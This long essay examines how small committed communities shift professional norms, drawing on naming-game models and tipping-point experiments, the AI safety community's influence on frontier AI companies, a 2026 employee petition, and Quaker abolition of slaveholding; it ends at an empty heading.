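# How small committed communities change professional norms, and what has moved safety practice at AI companies

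## Norms, committed communities and how to tell whether practice changed

A norm is a pattern of behaviour that people in a group follow because they expect others to follow it and to disapprove of those who do not. Every profession has norms, few of them written down, and most change slowly or not at all. Occasionally a small, close group has set out to change one, and conduct that a whole profession had tolerated became hard to defend. Since the early 2000s, a loose community of researchers, writers and funders has tried to change norms in the development of artificial intelligence (AI), which its members think could cause harm on the scale of a pandemic or a nuclear war, or worse. Some of them now work inside the companies that build the most capable systems, and those companies publish safety policies and let outsiders test their systems, which they did not do ten years ago. People inside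 and outside the community disagree about how much of this change the community caused.

### What makes a norm

The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri describes a norm as a rule that people prefer to follow provided they expect that others follow it (an empirical expectation) and that others think they ought to follow it (a normative expectation). This summary of her account comes from a review of her book *Norms in the Wild* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*.

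On some software teams, nobody adds code to the product until a colleague has read it. A norm sustains this practice. Each programmer reads her colleagues' code because she expects that they read hers and would think less of her for approving theirs unread. No law requires the reading, and although the company handbook may require it, a programmer can satisfy the handbook by clicking "approve" without reading the code. If she learns that half the team has stopped reading, she will probably stop too, even if she still believes that review is worthwhile.

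The *Social Norms* entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that people's behavior matches what they think is right only when they also believe that others will conform. A campaigner can therefore persuade people without changing what they do, because each is still waiting to see what the others do. Someone has to go first and keep going while it is still unrewarding, a role that small communities can fill.

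Such a community has dense ties, so that members know one another and word of a lapse gets around. It has a shared aim. And belonging costs something, whether a lower salary, ridicule or a career outside the usual track, which drives off the half-hearted. The people who remain form a committed minority: they keep to the new behaviour whatever the rest of the profession does. (How large a share they must reach before the others switch, the critical mass, is a question for experiments.)

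Most of the historical evidence comes from four groups. Over the eighteenth century the Quakers, a small Protestant denomination, went from owning slaves to expelling members who would not free them. From 1957 the Pugwash conferences brought Soviet and Western scientists together in private to talk about nuclear weapons. In 1974 a handful of molecular biologists asked colleagues around the world to hold off certain experiments with recombinant DNA (genetic material joined from different organisms). The next year, scientists meeting at Asilomar, California, agreed on safeguards under which most of the work could resume. The open-source security community, programmers who find and fix flaws in freely shared software, settled after long quarrels on coordinated disclosure, which means reporting a flaw privately to the software's maker and publishing it after a deadline.

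### The AI safety community

*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) describes the people who work to prevent severe harm from advanced AI as an epistemic community. Political scientists use the term for a network of experts whom decision-makers consult and who share standards of evidence, policy aims and beliefs about causes. Ahmed, then at Princeton, began the study in 2022, when the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried was putting large sums into the field through his FTX Future Fund. The team examined four ways the community develops and spreads its ideas: web forums and career advice, forecasts of AI progress, research papers, and prize competitions.

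The study opens with an imagined student who follows this route. She joins a campus group, reads the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, takes a job building language models at a technology company, and spends her free time reading safety papers on the community's forums. Ahmed and colleagues argue that many such careers, spread across companies, universities and policy organisations, give the community a lasting say in how everyone else discusses AI. On the philosophy podcast Overthink (*AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*), Ahmed added that recruits came from a few disciplines (computer science, engineering, mathematics, statistics, physics, some philosophy), read the same handful of books, did a good deal of unpaid work and posted research on forums without peer review. In an interview with Justin Hendrix (2024), *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, Ahmed called the community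 tight-knit and "very well distributed in places to have influence". Ahmed is a critic, who in the same interview urged policymakers to turn from speculative risks to tractable ones. But *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, a friendlier account by Campos and Schiff, also describes dense ties and a shared aim.

The community developed alongside the industry it hopes to change. Campos and Schiff trace the community to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2000 to speed up the arrival of human-level AI and redirected towards its dangers from 2005. Yudkowsky introduced DeepMind's founders to their first investor. Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano each led safety work at OpenAI before Amodei left to start a rival company, Anthropic, and Christiano left to start a research non-profit.

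Today the main frontier AI companies, those that train the most capable models, are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI (now SpaceXAI). The best-known Chinese developers are DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI. In the community, METR, which grew out of Christiano's non-profit, and Apollo Research test models for dangerous behaviour. Redwood Research and FAR.AI do technical research, and the MATS programme trains newcomers. MIRI, the Center for AI Safety and the Future of Life Institute address governments and the public, and PauseAI organises protests. Much of the community's discussion takes place on the LessWrong forum. The largest funder is Coefficient Giving, until recently called Open Philanthropy, a foundation with roots in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with a given sum.

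### Insular, alike and short of funders

Members of the AI safety community complain that it is closed. For *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), an interviewer asked 17 experts what mistakes the community had made. The most common themes included "being too insular", overly theoretical argument, and support for the companies racing one another. The interviewer picked people partly because they were easy to reach, and nobody from MIRI took part. Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, suspected that the insularity was deliberate, according to *What mistakes has the AI safety movement made?*, a fuller write-up of the same interviews.

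*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) mapped co-authorship in 6,442 conference papers on AI safety or on AI ethics, the field that studies discrimination, accountability and other present harms. It found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one field, and that 5% of the papers accounted for more than 85% of the connections between the two. Removing the 200 best-connected authors raised the share of collaborations within one field to 89.7%. Ethics researchers worked within their own field nearly as much as safety researchers did, so the figures are better evidence of a split between the fields than of one field being unusually closed. The data also exclude preprints and forum posts, where much safety work first appears.

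Critics also object to who works in AI safety and what they study. The philosopher Seth Lazar and the sociologist Alondra Nelson, in *AI safety on whose terms?* (2023), called the field a "near-monoculture". Transformer, a publication about AI, noted in *The AI safety movement needs normies* how few women hold technical roles in it. Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, used a language model to sort the titles and abstracts of 69,290 conference papers and found 2,182 about safety, of which 8 mentioned race. This count would miss papers that discuss race only after the abstract, but the gap is too wide for this to explain much of it. They also found that safety's share of accepted papers rose from 0.5% in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025, so the field is no longer as small as its reputation suggests.

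AI safety funding comes from a small number of sources. Campos and Schiff report that Open Philanthropy had given the field $330 million by 2023, and Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* puts its grants since January 2024 at more than $205 million. (The foundation is also Transformer's main funder.) The risk of relying on so few funders became clear in late 2022, when Bankman-Fried's exchange went bankrupt and the Future Fund dissolved with it. The field is also socially close-knit. Transformer wrote that it is hard to imagine a safety researcher in the San Francisco area without close friends, colleagues or lovers in the same office or at a frontier company. Campos and Schiff suspect that such closeness makes funders reluctant to pay for work the companies would find hostile.

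Closeness helps a community begin to change a norm. Alex Altair, an independent researcher, told Transformer that taking on someone he already knows is far easier than vetting a stranger. A group that trusts its members can also agree on a new rule quickly and notice who breaks it. Anton Leicht, a commentator on AI policy, would keep the community small for a different reason. According to Transformer, he fears that a badly run mass movement would squander the community's credibility as a body of experts. But closeness becomes a problem when the rule has to spread. Disapproval only influences people who care what the disapprover thinks, and an engineer who has never met anyone from the community, or who thinks it is a sect, has no reason to care.

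A closed community may also check its own claims poorly. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, examined ten papers on alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as people intend, and found that none cited an independent replication, outside audit or external test of its main result. This is weak evidence, because one person coded only ten papers and the study included none from other areas of AI for comparison.

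### Four levels of adoption

Getting a company to endorse a norm is easy. In 2017 AI researchers met at Asilomar, where biologists had once met, and drew up principles for beneficial AI. Several thousand of their colleagues signed, and more than a dozen other sets of principles followed, as *Activism by the AI Community* (2020) recounts. An outsider can learn very little from a signature alone about what the signatory actually does. It helps to separate four levels: a norm may be declared in public, written into policy, practised, or kept even when that means giving something up.

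A hypothetical company, Larkfield, sells AI models to banks. Larkfield declares a norm when its chief executive signs an open letter promising that no model will go on sale before specialists have tested whether it can help criminals break into computers. The norm becomes policy when the company adds a clause to its release procedure requiring two weeks of testing and the security team's signature before any launch. It becomes practice when the team tests the next three models for the full two weeks and holds one back until engineers have fixed a fault. Then a competitor announces a better model, Larkfield's largest customer threatens to leave, and the sales director asks for a launch in three days. If Larkfield completes the two weeks of testing and loses the customer, it has kept the norm at a cost. If it launches early and rewrites the clause the following week, it followed the norm only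 until doing so risked losing a customer.

Each level calls for its own evidence. A press release is enough to show that a company made a declaration, and a published document, such as a safety framework stating which dangerous capabilities the company tests for, is enough to show that it has a policy. Showing what the company does in practice takes test records, staff accounts or an outsider who was in the room. Critics use the word "safetywashing" for declarations that stand in for practice while development continues at full speed. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* reports that worry, but also reports that safety researchers inside the companies won a substantial allocation of computing power for their own work. The most demanding level can be seen only when a real conflict arises, because until then nobody, possibly including the company's own managers, knows whether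 the company follows a practice as a norm or only because it is convenient.

### Influence, accidents, law and profit

Suppose Larkfield does wait. Two members of the safety community on its security team may have argued for the rule over many lunches. Or thieves may have used a rival's model to rob a bank, a law requiring such tests may have been on its way, or the banks may have preferred a supplier that tested. Any of these would lead to the same clause in the same procedure.

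Funders also find it hard to tell what their grants changed. Open Philanthropy once granted $30 million to OpenAI, and Campos and Schiff describe the dispute that followed. Critics said the money helped OpenAI speed up a dangerous race. Defenders answered that OpenAI would otherwise have found other backers or raised money a little sooner, and that the grant may at least have bought some say over safety. Both arguments depend on what would have happened without the grant, which nobody can observe. Any claim that the community changed a company's conduct depends on the same kind of comparison.

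The historical cases are also hard to learn from because people remember them for succeeding. Suppose 100 small groups try to reform their professions, 94 of them close-knit, and only four succeed, all close-knit. A historian who studies only those four will conclude that close ties bring success. But 90 close-knit groups failed, and the success rate for close-knit groups, 4 in 94, is barely higher than the 4 in 100 for all groups. Real failures are easy to find. In July 1945, for example, the physicist Leo Szilard and some seventy colleagues on the American bomb project petitioned the president not to use the weapon on Japan until Japan had heard and refused the terms of surrender. They had expertise, close ties and a lot to lose, but the bombing went ahead in August.

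Some kinds of evidence can still separate a community's influence from other explanations. The simplest is dates, since a practice that began before an accident or a bill did not result from it, although companies do act early on laws they see coming. Documents are better evidence, because an accident puts pressure on a company to act but seldom determines what it does. If the rule a company adopts after a scandal repeats, clause by clause, a proposal that community members had circulated two years earlier, the community supplied the rule's content even though the scandal prompted its adoption. Lost business helps to rule out profit as the motive, because a company that keeps a rule while losing customers over it is not keeping it to please those customers.

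Changes within one company over time are more informative than comparisons between companies, even those under the same laws and in the same market. Anthropic's founders came out of the community, so if Anthropic proves more cautious than Meta, that may be only because cautious people founded it. The difference would be weak evidence that the community can change a company that began without it. Changes within a company are most informative when the people who argued for a practice leave. The practice has become a norm if their colleagues continue it and disapprove of those who don't, but if it lapses within months, it depended on the people who left.

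## How large a committed minority must be to change a convention

Estimates of the critical mass for a committed minority range from about 0.1% to about 40% of the group. They vary this widely because the studies make different assumptions about how people change their minds. Most of the theory starts from the naming game, a simple model in which people meet in pairs and settle on a name for something.

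### The naming game

Suppose everyone in a large office calls the coffee machine Bertha, except for a committed few who always call it Agnes and never learn another name. Two people meet at random, and one says a name she knows, picking at random if she knows both. If the listener already knows that name, both people forget the other name. If not, he learns it. A Bertha user who hears "Agnes" once therefore knows both names. He then keeps whichever name he hears next and forgets the other.

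Xie, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2011), in *Social consensus through the influence of committed minorities*, worked out how many Agnes loyalists it takes to convert the office. Let p be the committed share, a the share of persuadable people who know only Agnes, b the share who know only Bertha, and m the share who know both, so that m = 1 − p − a − b. In a very large office where anyone may meet anyone, the shares change at these rates:

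da/dt = −ab + m² + am + (3/2)pm

db/dt = −ab + m² + bm − pb

Each term gives the effect of one kind of meeting. When a persuadable Agnes user meets a Bertha user, the listener learns a second name, so both camps lose members at the rate ab. When two people who know both names meet, they agree on whichever one the speaker says, which adds to both camps equally (m²). The terms am and bm are each camp's net gains from people who know both. The last terms give the effect of the committed minority, whose members teach Bertha users a second name (−pb) and turn people who know both into Agnes users. The factor of 3/2 arises because someone who knows both names drops Bertha when he hears "Agnes" from a committed member, and also when he says "Agnes" to one, which he does half the time.

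Setting both rates to zero gives the states in which the mix of names in the office stops changing. In one of them, everybody says Agnes. When p is small, there is also a stable state in which most people still say Bertha and conversions in the two directions cancel out. An unstable state separates the two, and the office has to cross it to get from Bertha to Agnes. As p grows, the Bertha state and the unstable state move closer together, and at p = 9.79% they merge and disappear. As p passes that value, the share of the office that still knows only Bertha drops from 65% to zero, because the only remaining steady state is the one in which everybody says Agnes.

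The time needed to change a convention grows exponentially with the number of people when the minority is below the threshold, but only logarithmically when it is above. Above the threshold, an office of a million people would therefore take only twice as long as an office of a thousand. Boleslaw Szymanski, a member of the research team, said in RPI's press release *Minority Rules* (2011) that a minority below 10% would need a time "comparable to the age of the universe".

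These results come from a model, and Xie and colleagues offer only weak historical evidence for it. They note that the American civil rights movement took off shortly after the black share of the population passed 10%. But that share was also above 10% throughout the nineteenth century, and no similar shift followed.

### An experiment with 194 people

Before anyone ran a controlled test, guesses at the critical mass ranged from the 10% predicted by the naming game to the 30% or 40% that sociologists had proposed for women in leadership. In *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (2018), Centola, Becker and colleagues recruited 194 people online and randomly assigned them to ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, the software paired the members of a group, showed both partners the same photograph of a face and asked each to type a name for it. Players gained 10 cents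 if their names matched and lost 10 cents if they didn't. They saw only their partner's answer and did not know the size of their group.

Every group soon settled on one name. Confederates of the experimenters then began typing a different name and kept typing it until the game ended. *Data-informed modeling of the formation, persistence, and evolution of social norms* (2024) describes these confederates as computer bots. They made up between 15% and 35% of each group, though the largest share with a reported result is 31%. The ten groups formed five pairs, with confederates below 25% of one group and at or above 25% of the other.

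The five smaller minorities, which made up at most 21% of their groups, all failed. By the last round, an average of 6% of the other players were using the new name, and players who had tried it gradually went back to the old one. The five larger minorities succeeded, with between 72% and 100% of the other players adopting the new name when the minority was 25% to 27% of the group, and everyone adopting it at 31%. In one pair, the minority that succeeded had just one more member than the one that failed.

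The team had predicted a threshold of about 25% from earlier experiments on the same website, which makes the result more convincing than a number fitted afterwards. But no group had a minority between 21% and 25%, so the data show only that the tipping point for this game lies near that range. Centola and colleagues warn that 25% "is not expected to be a universal value".

The players switched names less readily than the people in the naming game, who may repeat a new name after hearing it once. Centola and colleagues could predict about 80% of the players' choices by assuming that each player typed whichever name she had seen most often in roughly her last twelve rounds.

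### Why the change is abrupt

Suppose a player switches when she has met the new name in at least seven of her last twelve rounds. If a committed share c are the only people using it, the chance of that is the sum, for k from 7 to 12, of C(12, k) × cᵏ × (1 − c)¹²⁻ᵏ, where C(12, k) is the number of ways to choose k rounds out of twelve. The chance is 1.4% for a minority of 25% and 0.07% for a minority of 15%. The larger minority is less than twice the size of the smaller, but it is 21 times as likely to meet a player's threshold for switching.

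Each player who switches makes the new name more common in what the others see. To estimate the effect, we can assume that every player fills her memory with twelve new rounds before choosing again, and tosses a coin if the names tie at six each (which raises the two chances of switching to 3.4% and 0.3%). With 25% committed, 3.4% of the other 75% switch, and use of the new name rises to 27.6%. At that level the chance of switching is 5.4%, which raises use to 29%. Use reaches only 36% after ten such turns, but then rises quickly, to 59% after fifteen turns and 99% after seventeen.

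With a committed minority of 15%, use of the new convention rises to 15.2% and stays there. With 24%, it levels off just under 30%. The threshold is 24.2%, the same as Centola and colleagues found in simulated populations of up to 100,000. Results for 24% and 25% minorities are similar for the first few turns, so a campaigner who counts early converts learns little about whether the campaign will succeed.

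### What moves the threshold

The threshold depends heavily on how attached people are to the old convention. In simulations by Centola and colleagues, a minority of a little over 10% is enough when people remember only their last four meetings, but it takes 40% when they remember a hundred. If players like the old name just enough to keep it whenever there is a tie, the threshold in the calculation above rises from 24.2% to about 29%. If they value the old name twice as much as the new one, it rises to about 43%. If they value the new name twice as much as the old one, Centola and colleagues find that less than 10% is enough.

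A committed minority can be much smaller if its members speak more often than other people. Mistry, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Committed activists and the reshaping of status-quo social consensus*, studied a naming game in which only the listener changes his mind and some people speak up to a thousand times as often as others. If the committed are chosen at random, they must make up 7.2% of the population. If they are the most active speakers, 0.1% to 0.2% is enough. In a population of 10,000, that is 10 to 20 people instead of about 720. This might encourage the AI safety community, which writes a great deal, although real colleagues, unlike listeners in the model, don't give every speaker the same hearing however often he repeats himself.

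Divisions within a population can hinder or help a committed minority. Mistry and colleagues also ran their model on a 2004 network of American political blogs, in which two camps seldom linked to each other, and found that the split made the old consensus harder to overturn. Co-authorship in AI safety and AI ethics, as Roytburg and Miller mapped it, is similarly divided. But *Analysis of the high dimensional naming game with committed minorities* (2015) found that the more varied the opinions of the uncommitted are, the smaller the minority needed to win them over. That would favour acting early, before a young profession settles on one of several competing habits. Commitment also varies from person to person, and *The Emergence of Consensus* (2017), a review of such models, reports thresholds from 10% to 40% in models that allow for this.

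People meet in groups as well as in pairs. Iacopini, Petri and colleagues (2022), in *Group interactions modulate critical mass dynamics in social convention*, added group meetings to the naming game and found that a very small minority could win if people were slow to give up a name they already knew. Slowness can help the minority because, in their model, people who have picked up the new name are slow to give that up too. The effect of group size was irregular, so the results give no simple rule for whether to campaign in large or small meetings.

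Delays and penalties, by contrast, can make a norm harder to change. Gërxhani and Bruggeman (2015), in *Time lag and communication in changing unpopular norms*, ran a laboratory experiment in which a norm could change only some time after people had come out in support of the change. The lag made change less likely, even though most participants stood to gain from the change. Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler (2021), in *Predicting social tipping and norm change in controlled experiments*, penalized people for nonconformity while a growing number of them came to prefer the alternative. A threshold model correctly predicted in 96% of cases whether a group would abandon the old norm. Many groups kept a norm that had become bad for them, even when the members set the penalty themselves, because they set it too high. Helping people see that others would also benefit led most groups to change.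 This last result may be more useful than any percentage to people trying to change a profession, since it suggests something a small group can do without growing.

### Applying the models to a company

In July 2026 employees of the frontier AI companies signed Pacing the Frontier (2026), a petition asking the US government to support work on tools for pacing AI development. The AI researcher Andrew Trask divided the number of signers at each company by the number of people who gave it as their employer on LinkedIn, and thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, reprinted the results:

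| Company | Share who had signed by 28 July 2026 | Staff on LinkedIn | Signers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9.8% | 5,567 | 546 |
| OpenAI | 3.3% | 10,473 | 350 |
| Google, including DeepMind | 1.9% | 10,219 | 199 |

LinkedIn headcounts are rough. Intelligibberish's *Every AI Safety Researcher Could Fit on One Flight* (2026) reported that OpenAI planned to have 8,000 employees by the end of the year, and its signers would be 4.4% of that number. The list also kept growing, and the programmer Simon Willison recorded a total of 1,324 signatures a few days later. If OpenAI's signatures grew in proportion, to about 385, they were still under 4% of its LinkedIn headcount.

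On these figures, Anthropic was almost exactly at the threshold of Xie and colleagues, and OpenAI was a third of the way there. Yet both companies endorsed the petition. The percentages explain little here, in part because signing once is much weaker than the commitment in the models. A committed person in the naming game says "Agnes" at every meeting until the game ends, while a signer can go back to working exactly as before. Some of her colleagues may never know that she signed. In the copy of the list that akrolsmir (2026) saved on 28 July in *Pacing the Frontier*, 267 of the 1,134 signers, nearly a quarter, withheld their names.

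A company also has a hierarchy. Centola and colleagues tested the version of critical mass theory in which members of the minority have no more power or money than anyone else, and the software paired players at random. At a company, a chief executive can delay a model and so change the work of thousands of people in an afternoon, whether or not they agree. Engineers can't order a delay even if a thousand of them want one. The petition's signers included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, whose signatures each mattered far more than an ordinary employee's. Executives can also hire people who share their views and move or dismiss those who don't, so the size of the minority is partly up to them. Some of their staff are as committed to speed as others are to caution, whereas nobody in the experiment was loyal to the old name.

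The models fit better lower in the hierarchy, among colleagues of similar rank who depend on one another's work. In a team of 24 programmers, 25% is six people. If those six always read a colleague's code before approving it and always ask whether theirs has been read, the other 18 will run into the practice often enough for it to catch on. But reading code carefully takes longer than approving it unread, so six may be too few.

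The analogy fails more fundamentally between companies because their incentives differ from the players'. A player in the experiment wanted to match her partner and cared little which name they used, but a company deciding whether to slow down may do best by rushing whatever its rivals do, as in the prisoner's dilemma from game theory. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described the companies' position in these terms, and the petition refers to "intense competitive pressure" against slowing down alone.

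Suppose two careful companies earn 3 each and two that rush earn 1 each, while a company that rushes against a careful rival earns 4 and leaves the rival with nothing. If a share s of a company's rivals are careful, it can expect 3s from being careful and 4s + (1 − s), or 3s + 1, from rushing. Rushing pays 1 more whether s is 10%, 25% or 90%, so there is no critical mass to reach. (With five main frontier companies in the United States, a committed quarter would in any case be one company and a bit.)

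A threshold reappears if rushing carries a penalty that rises with the number of careful companies. Suppose a company that rushes loses 4s, because recruits turn it down or customers leave once its rivals have shown that care is possible. A careful company then does better once s passes 25%. If the loss is only s, a company does better by rushing until every rival is careful, when the two choices do equally well.

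## Rules for a group's own members: Quaker slaveholding and refusing to work at AI companies

A group can also penalise its own members, and for most groups the heaviest penalty is expulsion. The Quakers of Pennsylvania and New Jersey began to expel slaveholders in 1776, 88 years after four of them had first asked the others to act against slavery. They started with advice that members were free to ignore, then gradually increased the penalties for ignoring it. Some members of the AI safety community think that nobody who shares its fears should work at a frontier AI company. Asking whether the Quakers' method would work in this community doesn't imply that building AI is anywhere near as wrong as owning people.

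### From protest to ban

Many Quakers (members of the Religious Society of Friends) owned slaves, even though Quakers refused to fight and believed that God's light could reach anyone. Thousands of Quakers lived in the sugar colony of Barbados, and after Pennsylvania was founded in 1682, William Penn and others bought Africans through Quaker contacts on the island, according to Friends Journal's *Slavery in the Quaker World*.

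In 1688 four men from Germantown, near Philadelphia, wrote a protest arguing that the slave trade broke the Golden Rule, encouraged theft and adultery, and might end in a revolt (Soderlund, *Quakers and Slavery*, 1985). Their local meeting passed it upwards with a note, quoted by the history site Bunk: "we think it not expedient for us to meddle with it here". The Yearly Meeting, which made the rules for Quakers across the region, also set the protest aside, because slavery had "so general a relation to many other parts", according to its minute, reprinted in Philadelphia Yearly Meeting's *Brief Statement of the Rise and Progress of the Testimony* (1843). Soderlund explains that members did not think they could outlaw the trade while Quakers elsewhere took part in it. An AI company makes much the same argument when it refuses to slow down before its rivals do.

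For the next forty years much of the pressure came from Chester County, west of Philadelphia. In 1716 Quakers there asked for a ban on buying newly imported slaves. The Yearly Meeting replied that members should avoid such purchases where they could, so as not to offend those who objected, but that "this is only caution and not censure". In 1729 the Chester Quakers tried again, arguing that since members were already forbidden to import slaves, they should not be allowed to buy slaves whom somebody else had imported. According to Soderlund (2023), in *John Woolman's Intersecting Testimonies against Enslavement, Colonialism and the Rum Trade*, the Yearly Meeting then consulted the local meetings. Several supported Chester, but Chesterfield, in New Jersey, objected strongly enough to block the proposal, and the only result was a firmer warning.

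One meeting could do this because Quakers waited for general agreement instead of voting. They called this agreement the "sense of the meeting" and took it to reflect God's will. A committed quarter of the members, which was enough to change the other players' choices in Centola's experiment, could not have passed a new rule while slaveholders kept objecting.

Opponents of slavery also had trouble publishing. From 1718 a committee called the Overseers of the Press checked manuscripts for anything likely to cause contention, and by the 1740s at least five of its seven members owned slaves, according to *Scripture, Silence, and Institutional Power* (2026). Quakers who published without the committee's permission could be disowned, or expelled. John Farmer, a visiting English preacher, and Ralph Sandiford, a Philadelphia merchant, both published and lost their membership.

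Benjamin Lay, who had seen slavery at first hand in Barbados, went further. One winter he stood outside a Philadelphia meetinghouse with one leg bare in the snow. According to HistoryNet, when worshippers told him he would make himself ill, he answered that they had no such pity for the half-dressed slaves in their fields. At the Yearly Meeting of 1738 he threw off his coat to reveal a soldier's uniform, ran a sword through a hollow book that hid a bladder of red juice, and spattered the people sitting near him. The Yearly Meeting had its clerk announce publicly that Quakers took no responsibility for him. HistoryNet reports that his meeting at Abington then disowned him, while Soderlund writes that his meeting in England had done so years before. According to Quakers in the World's *Eliminating Slavery amongst Quakers*, he was disowned for criticising other members in print. Soderlund thinks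 Lay probably encouraged the opponents of slavery who later took control, but he persuaded none of the Quakers in charge at the time.

By the 1750s the Yearly Meeting had different leaders. Soderlund estimated that 70% of its leaders owned slaves between 1681 and 1705, but only 10% did between 1754 and 1780. The figures don't separate leaders who changed their minds from those who died and were replaced. Either way, few of the leaders who decided to punish slaveholders owned slaves themselves. Fussell (2022), in *Black Resistance in the Ending of Quaker Slaveholding in Virginia and Maryland*, adds that reformers in those colonies began in 1756 by disciplining members for horse racing, gambling and drinking. These were pastimes of the slaveholding gentry, so the campaign weakened slaveholders before slaveholding itself became grounds for expulsion.

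John Woolman, a New Jersey tailor and shopkeeper, was much better than Lay at working within the rules. In 1742 his employer told him to write a bill of sale for an enslaved woman. He wrote it, then told his employer and the buyer that he thought slavekeeping was inconsistent with Christianity. He later refused such work. On his travels he stayed with slaveholders but insisted on paying for whatever their slaves did for him, which embarrassed his hosts without giving them grounds for complaint. He drafted an essay against slavery in 1746 but held it back until the Overseers of the Press had new members, who approved it for publication in 1754. His ally Anthony Benezet, a schoolteacher, taught Black children in his home at night and wrote many pamphlets.

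Also in 1754, the Yearly Meeting sent its members an epistle, an official letter, that condemned slavery at length. In it, the Meeting asked whether buying any slave, even one born in America, did not encourage merchants to import more, which removed the excuse that a buyer had no part in kidnapping. Historians disagree about who wrote the epistle. The Yearly Meeting's history suggests Benezet did, while an editor of Woolman's journal credits Woolman. Kaharas notes in *1754* that it arose from a concern of the Philadelphia delegates, who included Benezet but not Woolman.

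Some prominent Quakers bought slaves anyway in the summer of 1758. At the Yearly Meeting that September, members proposed punishing only future buyers, or waiting for God to open a way. Friends Journal's *Philadelphia Yearly Meeting, 1758* (1958) describes how Woolman listened in silence and then stood up. "It is not a time for delay," he told them. The meeting agreed to urge all slaveholders to free their slaves, and sent Woolman and three others to visit them at home. It also barred anyone who imported, bought or sold slaves from taking part in church business, and told local meetings to refuse their donations. But for another eighteen years, members could not be expelled for keeping the slaves they already had.

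| Year | What the Yearly Meeting told members | What happened to those who disobeyed |
|---|---|---|
| 1696 | Do not encourage slave imports | Nothing |
| 1715 | Do not import slaves | Other members advised them to stop |
| 1716 | Avoid buying newly imported slaves | Nothing |
| 1730 | Be very cautious about buying imported slaves | A warning from the local meeting |
| 1758 | Do not import, buy or sell slaves; free those you have | Importers, buyers and sellers lost their part in church business; owners received visits |
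| 1774 | Do not buy, sell or give away slaves | Disownment, if persuasion failed |
| 1776 | Free your slaves | Disownment, if persuasion failed |

### How the meetings enforced the rule

Quakers had a chain of meetings for enforcing rules long before they had a rule against slavery. Each member belonged to a monthly meeting, which handled discipline and could disown them. Several monthly meetings reported to a quarterly meeting, and the quarterly meetings reported to the Yearly Meeting, which made the rules. Each year the lower meetings had to answer standard questions about their members' conduct. From 1743, one of these questions was whether members avoided encouraging slave imports and buying imported slaves.

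Suppose a Quaker farmer bought a slave in 1759. The overseers of his monthly meeting, neighbours who watched over members' behaviour, would hear of it and report him. Other members would visit him, perhaps several times, and try to get him to admit he had done wrong. If he refused, he could no longer sit in meetings for discipline, and the monthly meeting would have to mention the case when it next answered the question on slaves. A lax meeting therefore had to lie in writing or admit its laxity to the meetings above it. Quakers also learned from the answers what other members did and disapproved of. In Bicchieri's account, expectations about these two things sustain a norm.

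Quaker meetings threatened expulsion more often than they used it. Philadelphia Yearly Meeting found little sign that local meetings had expelled many people for trading in slaves, and judged that its members had stopped the trade by 1774. Being barred from church business mattered most to those with a leading role in it. In *The Act of Manumission*, a student article on Philadelphia, Sottile argues that visits and the threat of losing office therefore influenced wealthy Quakers much more than craftsmen, who had no office to lose and needed slave labour. This is plausible, but the wills Sottile cites do not record who was a Quaker.

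### Cheap labour, war and resistance

Quakers may have given up slaves partly because slaves were a poor investment in Pennsylvania. Tully's *Patterns of Slaveholding in Colonial Pennsylvania* covers two rural counties between 1729 and 1758. An enslaved man cost about £45, and 35% to 40% of taxpayers each owned less than that, not counting land. Four years of an indentured servant's labour cost about £14, and immigrant ships kept bringing more servants. The richest 30% of property owners in Chester County held 85% of the slaves there, and Tully argues that they often held them as a mark of status.

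This helps explain how Quakers could afford the rule, but not why they adopted it when their neighbours, who paid the same prices, did not. The timing also fits poorly, because the Seven Years' War cut off the supply of servants in the late 1750s, just as the Yearly Meeting was tightening its rules. The war probably helped in a different way. In 1756 Quaker politicians gave up control of Pennsylvania's government rather than pay for fighting, and many Quakers took the violence on the frontier as a sign that God was displeased with them. The 1758 decision cites the war as a reason to free slaves.

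Enslaved people also forced their owners to confront the question of slavery. In 1750 two women, Grace and Jane, set fire to the tobacco barn of a Maryland Quaker, and the colony hanged them the following spring. In 1763 a man named Nace escaped from James Lee, a former Quaker, who hunted him down and shot him dead. Three young Quakers had joined the search, and their meeting disowned them after only a month of discussion. Fussell argues that such events did at least as much as Woolman's travels to convince Quakers in the region that slavery depended on violence. In most cases, the evidence shows only that resistance came before reform. The evidence of influence is stronger for James, a 14-year-old who in 1759 asked his owner's son, Warner Mifflin, whether James's children would always work in the fields so that Mifflin's could study. Mifflin never forgot the question. He freed his slaves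 in 1774, paid them compensation and became one of the best-known antislavery lobbyists in America.

### What the ban left undone

The ban did not free everyone whom Quakers had enslaved. Haverford College holds papers freeing 339 people between 1765 and 1790. Friends Journal's *Inside the 339 Manumissions and Beyond Project* gives two reasons why there are so few. Many Quakers had sold their slaves as opinion turned, and others left the Society. Some of the papers promised freedom only after more years of work or the owner's death. Laws farther south also restricted the freeing of slaves. Virginia's restrictions lasted until 1782. In North Carolina, the Yearly Meeting began taking legal ownership of its members' slaves in 1808 so that it could treat them as free, and by 1826 it legally owned 729 people.

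Quakers who opposed slavery did not necessarily want Black people in their meetings. When a Black couple wanted to marry in the Quaker manner, local Quakers would not let them use the meetinghouse, and Woolman held the wedding at home. McDaniel and Julye (2004) called their study of Quakers and African Americans *Fit for Freedom, Not for Friendship*.

The Society also shrank. HistoryNet reports that many Friends chose to keep their slaves and be disowned. Quakers had largely given up seeking converts and were already expelling people for marrying outsiders, so they may have found these losses easier to accept than a church that wanted to grow.

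### From the meetinghouse to Parliament

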